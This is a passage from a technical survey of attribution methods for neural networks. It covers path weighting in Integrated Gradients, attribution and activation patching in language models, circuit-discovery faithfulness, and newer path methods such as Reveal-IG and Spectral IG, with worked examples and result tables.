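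The opposite happens with ReLU(x − 1), whose output starts to rise only at x = 1. The baseline end gives 0 and the input end gives 2. Averaging the two endpoint scores gives the right answer for both networks, but only because the kink lies at the midpoint. If x moves from 0 to 4 in the first network, the endpoint scores are 4 and 0, so their average is 2, but the output still rises by 1.

Using the gradient at only one endpoint is therefore safe only if the gradient stays nearly constant along the path, as it does in the bias-free networks that Hesse and colleagues studied.

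### Activation patching

Few image classifiers come with a known correct score for each pixel, but researchers can directly measure the effect of a component inside a language model and compare gradient-based estimates with that measurement. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately.

The measurement is called activation patching, and it uses two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure has three steps:

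1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's activation, the numbers it outputs.
2. Run one of the prompts again, replacing one component's activation with its value from the other prompt.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and record the change in the metric.

Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary.

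Each component needs its own run, which becomes expensive. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between components. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, replaces these runs with a linear estimate. For a corrupted activation patched into the clean run, the estimate is

(a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken at the clean run,

where a is the activation and m is the metric. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once. Nanda calculates a 30,000-fold saving for every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

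The gradient comes from whichever run the patch modifies. Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run and so takes the gradient at the corrupted run. If the corrupted prompt is the baseline and the clean prompt is the input, this corresponds to α = 0. Most of the later studies below patch corrupted activations into the clean run and take the gradient at the clean run, which corresponds to α = 1.

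### How accurate one gradient is

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching in GPT-2 small, on a task that requires choosing between two names. The two methods agreed well for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation suits small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large one.

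Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found a similar pattern in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their components were features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few more interpretable directions. Using 30 prompts, they plotted the estimated effects against the exact ones. One gradient at the clean run was accurate for most features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Averaging gradients at ten points between the patched and clean activations was significantly more accurate there, so they used the average in their experiments. (Their printed formula omits the division by ten.)

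Underestimates matter most when researchers use the scores to decide which components to examine. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) identified two ways attribution patching can miss important components in *AtP*. Attribution patching still outperformed the other fast approximations they tested.

If only one component moves, uniform weighting along its path is exactly right. Let M(t) be the metric when the component has moved a fraction t of the way to its patched value, with all other components free to respond. Then

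M(1) − M(0) = ∫₀¹ M'(t) dt.

The left side is the patching effect, and the right side is the component's change multiplied by its average gradient. Attribution patching replaces the integral with M'(0), so its error is the completeness gap for a single feature when all the weight is at one endpoint. If M curves gently, the error is about M''(0)/2.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use this to correct the estimate by adding half the second derivative along the patch direction. For (2x₁ − x₁²) + x₂², the gradient at the input gives estimated output changes of 0 for returning x₁ to 0 and −2 for returning x₂ to 0. The correction adds −1 and +1, so both estimates become −1, which is exact. But for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the second derivative is also 0, so the corrected estimate is still 0.

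To handle larger changes, Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into several steps and apply the correction at each one. The table gives the mean absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The single gradient comes from the clean run.

| Model and task | One gradient | One gradient, corrected | Five steps, corrected | IG, ten steps |
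|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing a name | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |

In GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by a single gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the same correction overshot and doubled the error, because the activations moved too far for a second-order approximation.

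IG here moves one attention head at a time, so its error should approach zero as the number of steps grows. On Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3 percent with ten steps and 18.5 percent with 35, so using too few steps can't be its main cause. The method is also slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take 25 GPU-days per task.

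Researchers often say a single gradient is inaccurate because the component itself is saturated. For example, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses a path average on the grounds that a fully activated neuron has a gradient near zero.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error arises later in the network. The curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A neuron's own activation is therefore a poor indicator of whether its gradient is reliable.

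The errors are also systematic. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign, and that each component's error tends to recur across prompts. Averaging over prompts therefore doesn't remove them. Measuring a few prompts exactly and subtracting each component's typical error reduced the error of average effects by 75 to 79 percent on a factual-recall task. This method uses the gradient at the clean run and needs no intermediate points on the path.

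### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Many researchers look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that produce a behaviour. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied attribution patching to the connections, or edges, and removed those with the smallest estimated effects. For an edge from component u to component v, their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input.

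*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) compares EAP, which uses the gradient at the clean run, with a path-averaged version called EAP-IG. EAP-IG blends the word embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. All the components change together, so five steps give scores for every edge.

Their main measure was faithfulness. They ran the model on the clean prompt while replacing every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves the full model's performance, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt. They tested circuits in GPT-2 small on six tasks:

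- **Choosing a name:** EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6 when scored by the difference in logits, while circuits based on exact patching exceeded 0.8.
- **Gender bias in pronouns:** both methods exceeded 0.8, but fell somewhat short of exact patching in circuits of up to 500 edges.
- **Completing a range of years:** EAP-IG led EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits.
- **Naming a capital's country:** EAP-IG led by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.
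- **Subject–verb agreement:** EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges.
- **Naming a word's category:** with 2,000 edges, one version of EAP-IG was fully faithful, while EAP was only halfway there.

On subject–verb agreement, EAP scored the edge from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. Marks and colleagues also found that a single gradient underestimates effects in that layer.

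The version of EAP-IG that did best on word categories measures a patch's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's output probabilities and the original ones. EAP can't use this measure because the divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unpatched clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero. EAP-IG avoids this by using gradients at the blended prompts.

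### Two endpoints instead of one

Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging just the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs. Five-step EAP-IG beat this average only on subject–verb agreement. Two-step EAP-IG did worse than this average, although both use two gradients.

The positions of the gradients along the path may explain this. If the output curves at a constant rate along the path, the gradient changes linearly, so averaging several gradients gives the gradient at their mean position. IG's exact integral then equals the gradient at the midpoint, 0.5.

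| Method | Gradient positions (0 = corrupted, 1 = clean) | Mean position |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, two steps | 0.5, 1 | 0.75 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.6 |
| Both endpoints | 0, 1 | 0.5 |

Averaging the gradients at the two endpoints is the trapezoidal rule with one interval, so it is exact in this case. It therefore approximates uniform weighting and isn't evidence for concentrating the weight at the ends.

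In tests on three of the tasks, faithfulness was similar for any number of steps above two, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps for IG. Hanna and colleagues suggest that few steps are enough because the clean and corrupted prompts are probably closer together than a photograph and a black image, and because finding a faithful circuit may not require an accurate integral.

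Their comparison with exact patching supports the second reason. EAP-IG's errors were generally smaller than EAP's, but only by a tiny fraction of their size. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the exact ones, at above 0.8 on every task. However, EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately, and EAP-IG's ranking was better only among roughly the top 50, the edges that matter most for a small circuit.

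### Later benchmark results

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark for such methods with four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts of the model to keep did best at finding circuits. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the benchmark's two best attribution methods are EAP and the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs. EAP, which uses a single gradient, thus remains competitive, although it failed badly on some of Hanna and colleagues' tasks.

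The same paper reports how far the behaviour of EAP's circuits is from that of the full Llama 3.1 model. Averaged over circuit sizes and tasks, the distance was 0.08 when EAP used activations from a contrasting prompt as the baseline and 0.15 when it used average activations. So the choice of baseline can matter a great deal even when the gradient always comes from the same endpoint. The paper also notes that one-step EAP-IG in the benchmark differs from EAP, which takes its gradient at the original input. Results for "one step" are hard to interpret unless the researchers say which endpoint they used.

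### Why patching doesn't settle the weight for inputs

Activation patching changes one component and lets the rest of the model respond. IG moves all the features together and divides the output's total change among them. Two functions from an earlier section show that the methods can disagree even when every gradient is exact. Both features move from 0 to 1, and each entry is the score for one feature, which is the same for both.

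| Method | x₁x₂ (both needed) | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (either suffices) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one feature into the baseline, or use the baseline gradient | 0 | 1 |
| IG | ½ | ½ |
| Patch one feature out of the input, or use the input gradient | 1 | 0 |

Nanda uses the logical circuits "A and B" and "A or B" to make the same point about patching. The two directions of patching correspond to adding a player alone and removing it last in a cooperative game. In this table, each endpoint gradient perfectly predicts the result of its own patching experiment, but its scores sum to 0 or 2, while the output changes by 1. An endpoint gradient can therefore pass a patching test without being a good way to divide the total change in output.

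Components of a language model also depend on one another in a way that pixels do not. If one attention head passes a signal to a head in a later layer, patching either head may remove the whole effect, so adding their scores can count that effect twice. Nanda notes that attribution-patching scores add up within a layer but not across layers.

Finding a circuit is a third problem, because the faithfulness test replaces many edges at once. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate scores for individual components do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG even produced more faithful circuits than exact patching in their experiment on word categories, but they caution that this may be because it left out components that lower the model's performance.

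Even if a pixel's score should equal the effect of removing that pixel alone, no fixed weight on the IG path would achieve this for every model. For x₂², removing the feature lowers the output by 1, and the gradient along the path is 2α, so the weighted score is correct only if the weight's mean position is ½, as it is for IG. For x₁x₂, removing either feature also lowers the output by 1, but each gradient is α, so the mean position must be 1, which requires putting all the weight on the input.

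## Does the path show how a prediction forms?

Kamalov and colleagues recommend path weights partly because they think the baseline end shows how a prediction begins and the input end shows how it is completed. They also say that varying the weight can reveal early-stage biomarkers of dementia at the baseline end and dominant disease patterns at the input end. Their experiment used only one weight, so it can't support this claim. A position on the path between a baseline image and a person's scan also has no connection with how far that person's dementia has progressed.

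The idea goes back to the 2016 paper in which Sundararajan and colleagues plotted gradient maps for photographs at increasing brightness. The largest gradients lay on strong, distinctive patterns at low α and on subtler ones at high α. They speculated that the network's computation loosely resembles a procedure that first predicts from distinctive features and then fine-tunes the prediction with weaker ones. They also acknowledged that scaling the image induces this sequence artificially.

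A more careful claim, which leaves the model's computation aside, is that the path records which features change the output first as the image fades in from the baseline. This is true by definition for a given baseline, but it may reveal little about the prediction for the full image.

### Path position, time and depth

A network classifies a photograph in one pass, at full brightness. IG with 50 points runs 50 images through every layer of the network. The gradient at α = 0.1 therefore comes from a complete pass on a dim image, which the network never performs when it classifies the original.

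Implementation invariance, which Kamalov and colleagues prove for their own method, means that α cannot be read as depth in the network. Suppose a network adds two terms, one for each of two non-negative features, x₁ and x₂. It could compute the term for x₁ in its first layers and the term for x₂ in its last layers, or the reverse. ReLUs leave non-negative numbers unchanged, so they can carry a value forward until it is needed. Both designs compute the same function and have the same gradients at every α, so no weighting of the path can distinguish them.

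The bias-free networks that Hesse and colleagues trained are real classifiers that illustrate the same point. They have as many layers as the ordinary versions, but with a zero baseline their gradients are constant along the path, so no feature contributes earlier or later than another.

Some networks do process their input in order. Sundararajan and colleagues also studied an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, and multiplied the embeddings of ten words by the same α. The LSTM reads all ten words from first to last at every α, so the position on the path is unrelated to how far the network has read.

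### How the baseline changes the order

According to the curvature formula, weighting the baseline end gives a feature more credit when its contribution grows more slowly later in the path. Where this slowing happens depends on the values the path passes through, so a different baseline can reverse the ranking of two features.

Suppose a model's output is the sum of two terms, one for each of two pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

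- Pixel 1's term equals 1 for brightness between 0.1 and 0.6. It falls in a straight line to 0 at brightness 0 on one side and 0.7 on the other.
- Pixel 2's term equals 1 between 0.4 and 0.9, and falls in the same way to 0 at 0.3 and 1.

Both pixels have brightness 0.5 in the photograph, so the output is 2. With a black baseline, their brightness at position α is α/2. Pixel 1's term rises between α = 0 and α = 0.2, and pixel 2's between 0.6 and 0.8. With a white baseline, the brightness is 1 − α/2, and the two terms swap intervals.

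| Baseline | Pixel that raises the output first | IG | Scores with weight 2α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Pixel 1 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| White | Pixel 2 | (1, 1) | (1.4, 0.2) |

Both rows use the same model and photograph. IG gives the same scores with either baseline, but the input-end weight reverses the ranking.

Features that match the baseline don't change along the path, so they have no place in the order. With a black baseline, this applies to the black parts of the killer whale in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), although with a white baseline they would change more than any others. The article also considers a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. Zero blood sugar is fatal, so with a baseline of zero, the path for a patient with normal blood sugar starts at values that would indicate an emergency the patient doesn't have.

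### How networks respond to faded images

Even with a fixed baseline, the order is informative only if the network treats a faded image as a weaker version of the same evidence. Hesse and colleagues tested this almost directly by multiplying normalised ImageNet photographs by α, which produces the images on an IG path from a zero baseline. As α fell, the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply, while that of the bias-free version did not change. AlexNet's attribution maps for a photograph of a reflex camera also differed clearly between α = 0.3 and full contrast.

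*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested how well three networks and five people sorted photographs into 16 categories. At full contrast, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and the people scored between 91 and 94 percent, and AlexNet scored 84 percent. At 1 percent contrast, the people and every network except VGG-16 scored about 6 percent, which is chance level. As contrast fell, the networks' answers were increasingly concentrated in a few categories, while the people's answers stayed fairly evenly spread. Near the baseline, a rise in the output for "dog" may therefore partly reflect a shift away from the network's default answer.

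Networks differ in how far contrast can fall before they lose accuracy. In *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018), Inception-v3 and VGG-16 were among four networks that largely kept their accuracy down to 40 percent contrast, while four others, including ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, deteriorated rapidly as contrast fell. *Manifestation of Image Contrast in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that training can make networks insensitive to contrast even at extremely low levels.

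The results for GoogLeNet seem to conflict with the 2016 finding that a network of this type had nearly reached its final probability by α = 0.2 for most photographs. But fading to black differs from losing contrast around grey, and the trained networks may have differed too. Anyone using a path plot should therefore measure their own network's accuracy on images faded towards their chosen baseline.

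Sarpong and Commey call a model's behaviour on inputs far from its training data "extrapolation, not interpretation". They are discussing tests that delete features, but the criticism also applies to inputs along the path. It is too strong for a slightly dimmed photograph, which could easily occur in a training set, but it fits molecules better. Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the descriptions of molecules down to zero, producing inputs in which an atom is, say, 30 percent carbon. Training doesn't necessarily constrain the network's output at such values, although Sundararajan and colleagues argue that they won't be spurious for the network because they stay between 0 and 1.

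One response is to keep the path close to real data. Manifold Integrated Gradients, as *FRInGe* (2026) describes it, follows the shortest curves on a surface that a generative model learned from data. This adds a second model, which may be wrong. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) also learns its path, and states that it can't prove the path stays on the true data manifold.

The practical gain is also unclear. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* scores methods by insertion score minus deletion score. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, Manifold Integrated Gradients scored 0.160 and ordinary IG scored 0.159. Either the learned surface approximated real images poorly, or unrealistic inputs were not IG's main problem on this test.

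### Reveal-IG: from uncertainty to the image

In June 2026, Murphy and Shrestha proposed a path on which position has a clearer meaning. Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces each faded image with a probability distribution over images, called a probe. The probe is broad at the start and narrows around the input. Instead of the output at one point, the method tracks the average output over the probe:

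G(θ) = E[F(z)], with z drawn from the probe q_θ.

For photographs, the probe gives each colour channel of each pixel an independent normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. In normalised units, the mean moves from 0 to the pixel's actual value, and the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.25. The score of feature i includes the effects of both changes:

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂μᵢ · dμᵢ/dt + ∂G/∂ℓᵢ · dℓᵢ/dt] dt, where ℓᵢ = log σᵢ².

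The software estimates these gradients from 10 random images at each of 50 steps. By the same argument as for IG, the scores sum to the average output at the end of the path minus the average output at the start. Completeness therefore holds for G but generally not for F, because the path ends at noisy copies of the photograph rather than the photograph itself.

Let F(z) = z² be a model with one feature, whose value is 1. IG with a zero baseline gives the feature a score of 1, because it compares the output at 1 with the output at 0. Reveal-IG starts from not knowing the feature's value. The average of z² is μ² + σ², which is already 1 at the start of the path and 1.0625 at the end, so Reveal-IG gives a score of 0.0625.

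Murphy and Shrestha first tested the method on functions of two variables. They moved a small bump in the function around a circle while explaining the output at a fixed point far from the bump. The IG scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. The Reveal-IG scores also changed, but less. This is direct evidence that IG's scores can depend on structure far from the input, at positions that would count as "early" in the prediction.

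They then compared methods on ImageNet. The table shows some of their results for ResNet-50, including a version of Reveal-IG that ends with almost no noise. Blur-IG follows a path from a blurred image to a sharp one. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion, ranked by size of score | Insertion minus deletion, positive scores only | Share of positive credit on the object |
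|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.518 |
| IDG | 0.177 | 0.100 | 0.614 |
| Blur-IG | 0.199 | 0.085 | 0.566 |
| Reveal-IG, final σ = 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 |
| Reveal-IG, final σ = 1/256 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.537 |

Reveal-IG's clearest advantage is in separating evidence for the class from evidence against it. On ViT-B/16 it ranked first in all three columns.

In the last row, where the path ends at practically the original photograph, Reveal-IG keeps only 21 to 30 percent of its lead over IG. Most of the gain thus seems to depend on explaining the average output for noisy copies. However, lowering the final noise also changes the noise levels along the rest of the path, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the endpoint.

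For tables of data, the probe draws each feature's value from the training set, with values close to the actual one becoming increasingly likely. This requires no model gradients, so it also works for decision trees. Results on three regression datasets were mixed. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did better than Reveal-IG on all three in a test of whether the scores' signs predict the direction of change. Reveal-IG also took about 1.5 seconds per explanation, roughly a thousand times as long as IG.

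Position on this path measures how precisely the probe specifies the input. An early contribution shows how the expected output changes while the pixel values are very uncertain, and a late one shows how it changes as they become nearly certain. Each random image passes through the whole network, so position doesn't represent a stage of the computation here either.

The noisy images are also unlike ordinary photographs, because the noise is independent at each pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated. When Geirhos and colleagues added modest noise, VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90 to 44 percent, while people's fell only from 81 to 75 percent. Averaging smooths out erratic responses to individual noisy images, but it can't remove a bias common to all the responses.

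Murphy and Shrestha measured where attribution accumulates along the path. Blur-IG, like IG, accumulates most of it early, IDG right at the start, and Reveal-IG late. If this timing showed how the network forms a prediction, it shouldn't depend so heavily on the method. Murphy and Shrestha consider late accumulation a good sign, because the attribution comes once the probe has become informative. But the late timing is largely a result of Reveal-IG's path, which begins with images of pure noise.

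### Spectral Integrated Gradients: coarse structure first

Spectral Integrated Gradients, published in May 2026, changes the order in which an individual image's content appears along the path. It applies singular value decomposition to the difference between input and baseline, which splits the difference into simple patterns ranked by strength. The path introduces the strongest patterns first. In photographs, these usually capture broad shapes, while the weakest capture fine texture and noise.

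An overlap parameter ω controls how strict the order is. A pattern with strength σᵢ (a singular value here, not a standard deviation) starts to appear at position

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁),

where σ₁ is the greatest strength, and it is complete at sᵢ + ω. With the default ω = 0.4, the strongest pattern appears between positions 0 and 0.4, one half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the faintest between 0.6 and 1. With ω = 1, all the patterns grow together and the method is ordinary IG. The path runs from the actual baseline to the actual input, so unlike Reveal-IG, it satisfies completeness for the model's own output.

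On ImageNet, the method raised the insertion-minus-deletion score from 0.159 to 0.342 for ResNet-18 and from 0.192 to 0.378 for InceptionV3. Its scores also varied less with the choice of baseline. Across a zero image, an average colour and a blurred copy, they ranged from 0.314 to 0.345 on ResNet-18, while IG's ranged from 0.156 to 0.304. Neither this paper nor Murphy and Shrestha's tests the method proposed in the other.

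The paper says that attribution accumulates only after the classifier has identified the object. However, the order of the patterns depends only on the image and the baseline, since the decomposition does not use the network. So even if broad shapes raise the output before texture does, that is not evidence that the network processes shape first.

Kapishnikov and colleagues chose a very different order for Guided Integrated Gradients, which introduces the least important pixels first. Both methods produce cleaner maps than IG, so a clean map doesn't show that its path follows the order of the computation.

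A coarse-to-fine order isn't reliably better, either. In the paper's tests, three other ways of separating coarse structure from detail had average scores of 0.273 to 0.351 over nine combinations of dataset and network, compared with 0.405 for the default method. One of the three scored below ordinary IG, which follows a straight line and averages about 0.288 over the same combinations. On text, a strict order lowered the score in three of four tests. By the paper's own account, its mathematical argument justifies how the path is built but doesn't establish that the attributions are faithful.

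### Reading a plot of gradients by position

A plot of each feature's gradient against α still shows which scores depend on the choice of weight, because those features have sloping curves instead of flat ones. A sudden jump in a curve marks a level of brightness or contrast at which part of the network switches on or off. The interpretation of a rising weight that Kamalov and colleagues derived by averaging over baselines also still holds, because it requires no assumption about how predictions form.

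The plot doesn't show that the network used one feature before another, or that a late contribution depended on an early one. Each curve describes a feature's effect while all the others are equally faded, so a feature may appear late only because its effect depends on a second feature reaching a certain strength. Repeating the plot with a different baseline is an easy check. If the order reverses, as in the two-pixel example, the order reflects the route between baseline and input.

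None of the path-attribution papers discussed so far compares the order of features on the path with readouts from successive layers. The closest evidence is Sundararajan and colleagues' plots, which show that the intermediate layers level off too. In the deepest of these layers, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance between the activations for the faded and the full photograph is below 0.01 once α exceeds 0.6. The plots show that the whole network changes little over the last part of the path, but not which features affect which layers.

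A direct test would train a simple classifier on each layer's activations for full-strength images. Researchers could then remove one feature at a time, record the first layer at which the classifier's output changes, and compare the resulting order of features with their order along the path under several baselines. Because of implementation invariance, any agreement would be specific to the networks tested and could disappear in another network that computes the same function.

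## What would justify a weighting

Position on the path doesn't show how a prediction forms, so a weight needs some other justification. Researchers have chosen weights to answer a stated question, raise a test score or produce cleaner maps. Of these, only a stated question can determine the weight before anyone computes an attribution.

### Deriving the weight from a question

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat attribution as approximating a complex model with a simple one on a chosen set of inputs. The user picks a class of simple models (usually linear), a random way of altering the input, and a loss that measures the mismatch between the two models. The attribution is the coefficients of the simple model with the lowest average loss. Eight methods fit this description, including IG, gradient × input, KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a linear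 model to the outputs on randomly masked inputs.

For IG with a zero baseline, the random alteration multiplies the whole input by a number α between 0 and 1. The loss compares slopes instead of outputs, so Han and colleagues call it gradient matching. With a general baseline, and with α drawn from a density g, the average loss for coefficients wᵢ is

Σᵢ ∫₀¹ g(α) [(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) hᵢ(α) − wᵢ]² dα,

where hᵢ(α) is again the gradient of feature i at position α. Under squared error, the best single number to represent a varying quantity is its mean. The loss is therefore lowest when

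wᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) ∫₀¹ g(α) hᵢ(α) dα,

which is weighted IG. Han and colleagues prove this for a uniform α, which gives IG, and for an α drawn uniformly between a and 1, which approaches gradient × input as a approaches 1. Their proof works for any probability distribution, so it covers every normalised g. All features must share the same α, because otherwise the altered inputs would leave the straight line.

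On this account, g states which faded versions of the input the linear summary should describe. Some questions determine it completely.

| Question | Normalised weight |
|---|---|
| How does the whole change from baseline to input divide among the features? | 1 everywhere |
| Which features account for the change from half strength to full strength? | 2 from α = ½ to 1, and 0 before |
| What distinguishes the input from a copy faded to a random strength? | 2α |
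| Which features matter for a tiny change to the input? | all at α = 1 |

The loss alone can't determine g. In the model (2x₁ − x₁²) + x₂², with both features moving from 0 to 1, the average losses are as follows.

| Scores | Positions drawn uniformly | Positions drawn from 2α |
|---|---|---|
| IG: (1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weight 2α: (2/3, 4/3) | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Each pair of scores fits best on its own distribution. The weight 2α has the lowest loss in the table, but only because the slopes vary less over the positions it emphasises. Putting all the weight on any single position would reduce the loss to zero.

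Han and colleagues prove a general "no free lunch" theorem that if an attribution fits the model well on one set of altered inputs, there is always another set on which its largest loss is at least d. Here d is the smallest worst-case loss that any model in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. They construct the second set by drawing a line from the input they are explaining to the input where the attribution fits worst. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem imposes no limit, which is consistent with all normalised weights agreeing on linear models. For other models, the badly fitted inputs may lie far from the path, where no choice of g can help.

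Han and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing among methods. If the complex model already belongs to the simple class, the explanation should recover it exactly. IG fails this test for a linear model because it returns each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Leaving out that multiplication fixes the problem for every normalised g, so the rule gives no basis for choosing one weight over another. They otherwise advise choosing the set of alterations that suits the application.

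### Tuning the weight to a score

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, use a test score to choose the weights. As in their work on training data, the weights apply to subset sizes rather than path positions, but the players are now features. The worth of a subset is the model's expected prediction when only those features are known, minus its average prediction. A feature's attribution is a weighted average of what it adds to the worth of subsets of each size.

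To compare weights, Kwon and Zou reveal the features one at a time, in descending order of absolute score. After each step they record the distance between the expected prediction and the actual one. The sum of these distances is the prediction-recovery error, and a low value means a few features suffice to recover the prediction. For each input, the algorithm tries every candidate weight and keeps the one with the lowest error. Kwon and Zou count 13 candidates, although their appendix lists 12: ten Beta distributions, the effect of adding a feature alone, and the effect of adding it after all the others.

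In a simulation with 100 correlated features and a linear model, the average recovery error was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for the effect of adding a feature last, and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. The choice of weight would not matter for a linear model on an IG path, but subset size matters in the simulation because known features carry information about correlated features that are still unknown.

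Kwon and Zou also found that a feature's contribution was most informative, but had the largest estimation error, when the feature was added last. For training data, small subsets were more informative, so a weight that works for one kind of player can be a poor choice for another.

WeightedSHAP's improvement in recovery error follows largely from its design. The candidate weights include the uniform weight, which gives the Shapley value, so WeightedSHAP can never score worse than the Shapley value on the criterion used to select the weight, as Kwon and Zou state. Adding candidates can lower the error but never raise it. The result shows how much the choice of weight can change this score, but not that the chosen attribution is more faithful in any other sense.

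Kwon and Zou's results are more informative on a different measure, which compares the partial predictions with the true labels instead of the model's own output. On a fraud dataset, WeightedSHAP reached an AUC (a measure of how well predictions separate two classes) of 0.995 with 14 features, a level the Shapley value never reached. This evidence isn't fully independent, because both measures reveal features in the same order and rely on the same estimate of the expected prediction.

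Selecting a different weight for each input also costs WeightedSHAP its linearity, as it does LeftIG, because the weight then depends on the model.

Tuning a path weight in this way would be even easier, because once the gradients along the path are in memory, trying another g requires only a new weighted sum and another run of the test. Suppose ten weights are equally good and their measured scores differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The one with the highest score will look about 0.015 better than it is, and this advantage will disappear on new images. Tuning on one set of images and testing on another removes this bias, but it doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

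Sometimes the score measures what the user needs. For example, a doctor with time to check only three measurements may want the three that best recover the prediction. A direct search for those three may then do better than a search over weights. Another common score, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the actual change in output after a random alteration and the change that the attributions predict. Sarpong and Commey give the formula for the attribution that minimises infidelity, so someone who cares only about that score doesn't need a path weight.

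### Why a good ranking may need more than a weight

Many papers, including several on path weights, judge an attribution by an insertion test. Li and colleagues study a version called inclusion AUC, which adds up the worth of the top feature, the top two features, and so on. They prove that the Shapley value can miss the best ranking by this measure, because one can alter a game with three or more players (here, features) so that a different set of rankings becomes optimal without changing any player's Shapley value.

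The reason is that there are fewer scores than worths. With ten players, a game that assigns zero to the empty set has 1,023 other worths, and any linear rule reduces them to ten scores. At least 1,013 independent directions of change therefore leave the scores unaffected. Li and colleagues prove their theorem only for the Shapley value, but this counting argument applies to every semivalue, so changing the weight doesn't remove the problem.

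They also give two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking has the highest possible inclusion AUC, but when they add the games together, the Shapley ranking of the combined game has the lowest. By linearity, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the two games, but the best ranking for the combined game depends on how the games combine.

Their experiments on 12 tabular datasets give little support for tuning a weight in general. They computed ten Beta weightings for a small tree-based model on each dataset and reported only the best. The Banzhaf value, which has nothing to tune, did better than that best weighting on eight of the 12 datasets. Nonlinear methods came first on ten, but no single method was best on all 12, and many of the differences were small.

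### Ways of removing a feature

Insertion and deletion tests also depend on what replaces a missing feature. For the linear model F = x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (0.9, 0.6), replacing a feature with black (0) lowers the output by 0.9 for x₁ and 1.2 for x₂, so a deletion test favours ranking x₂ first. Replacing it with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the output by 0.4 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, so the test favours ranking x₁ first. With a black baseline, every normalised weight gives the attributions (0.9, 1.2), which agree with the ranking favoured by the black-replacement test but not the mid-grey one.

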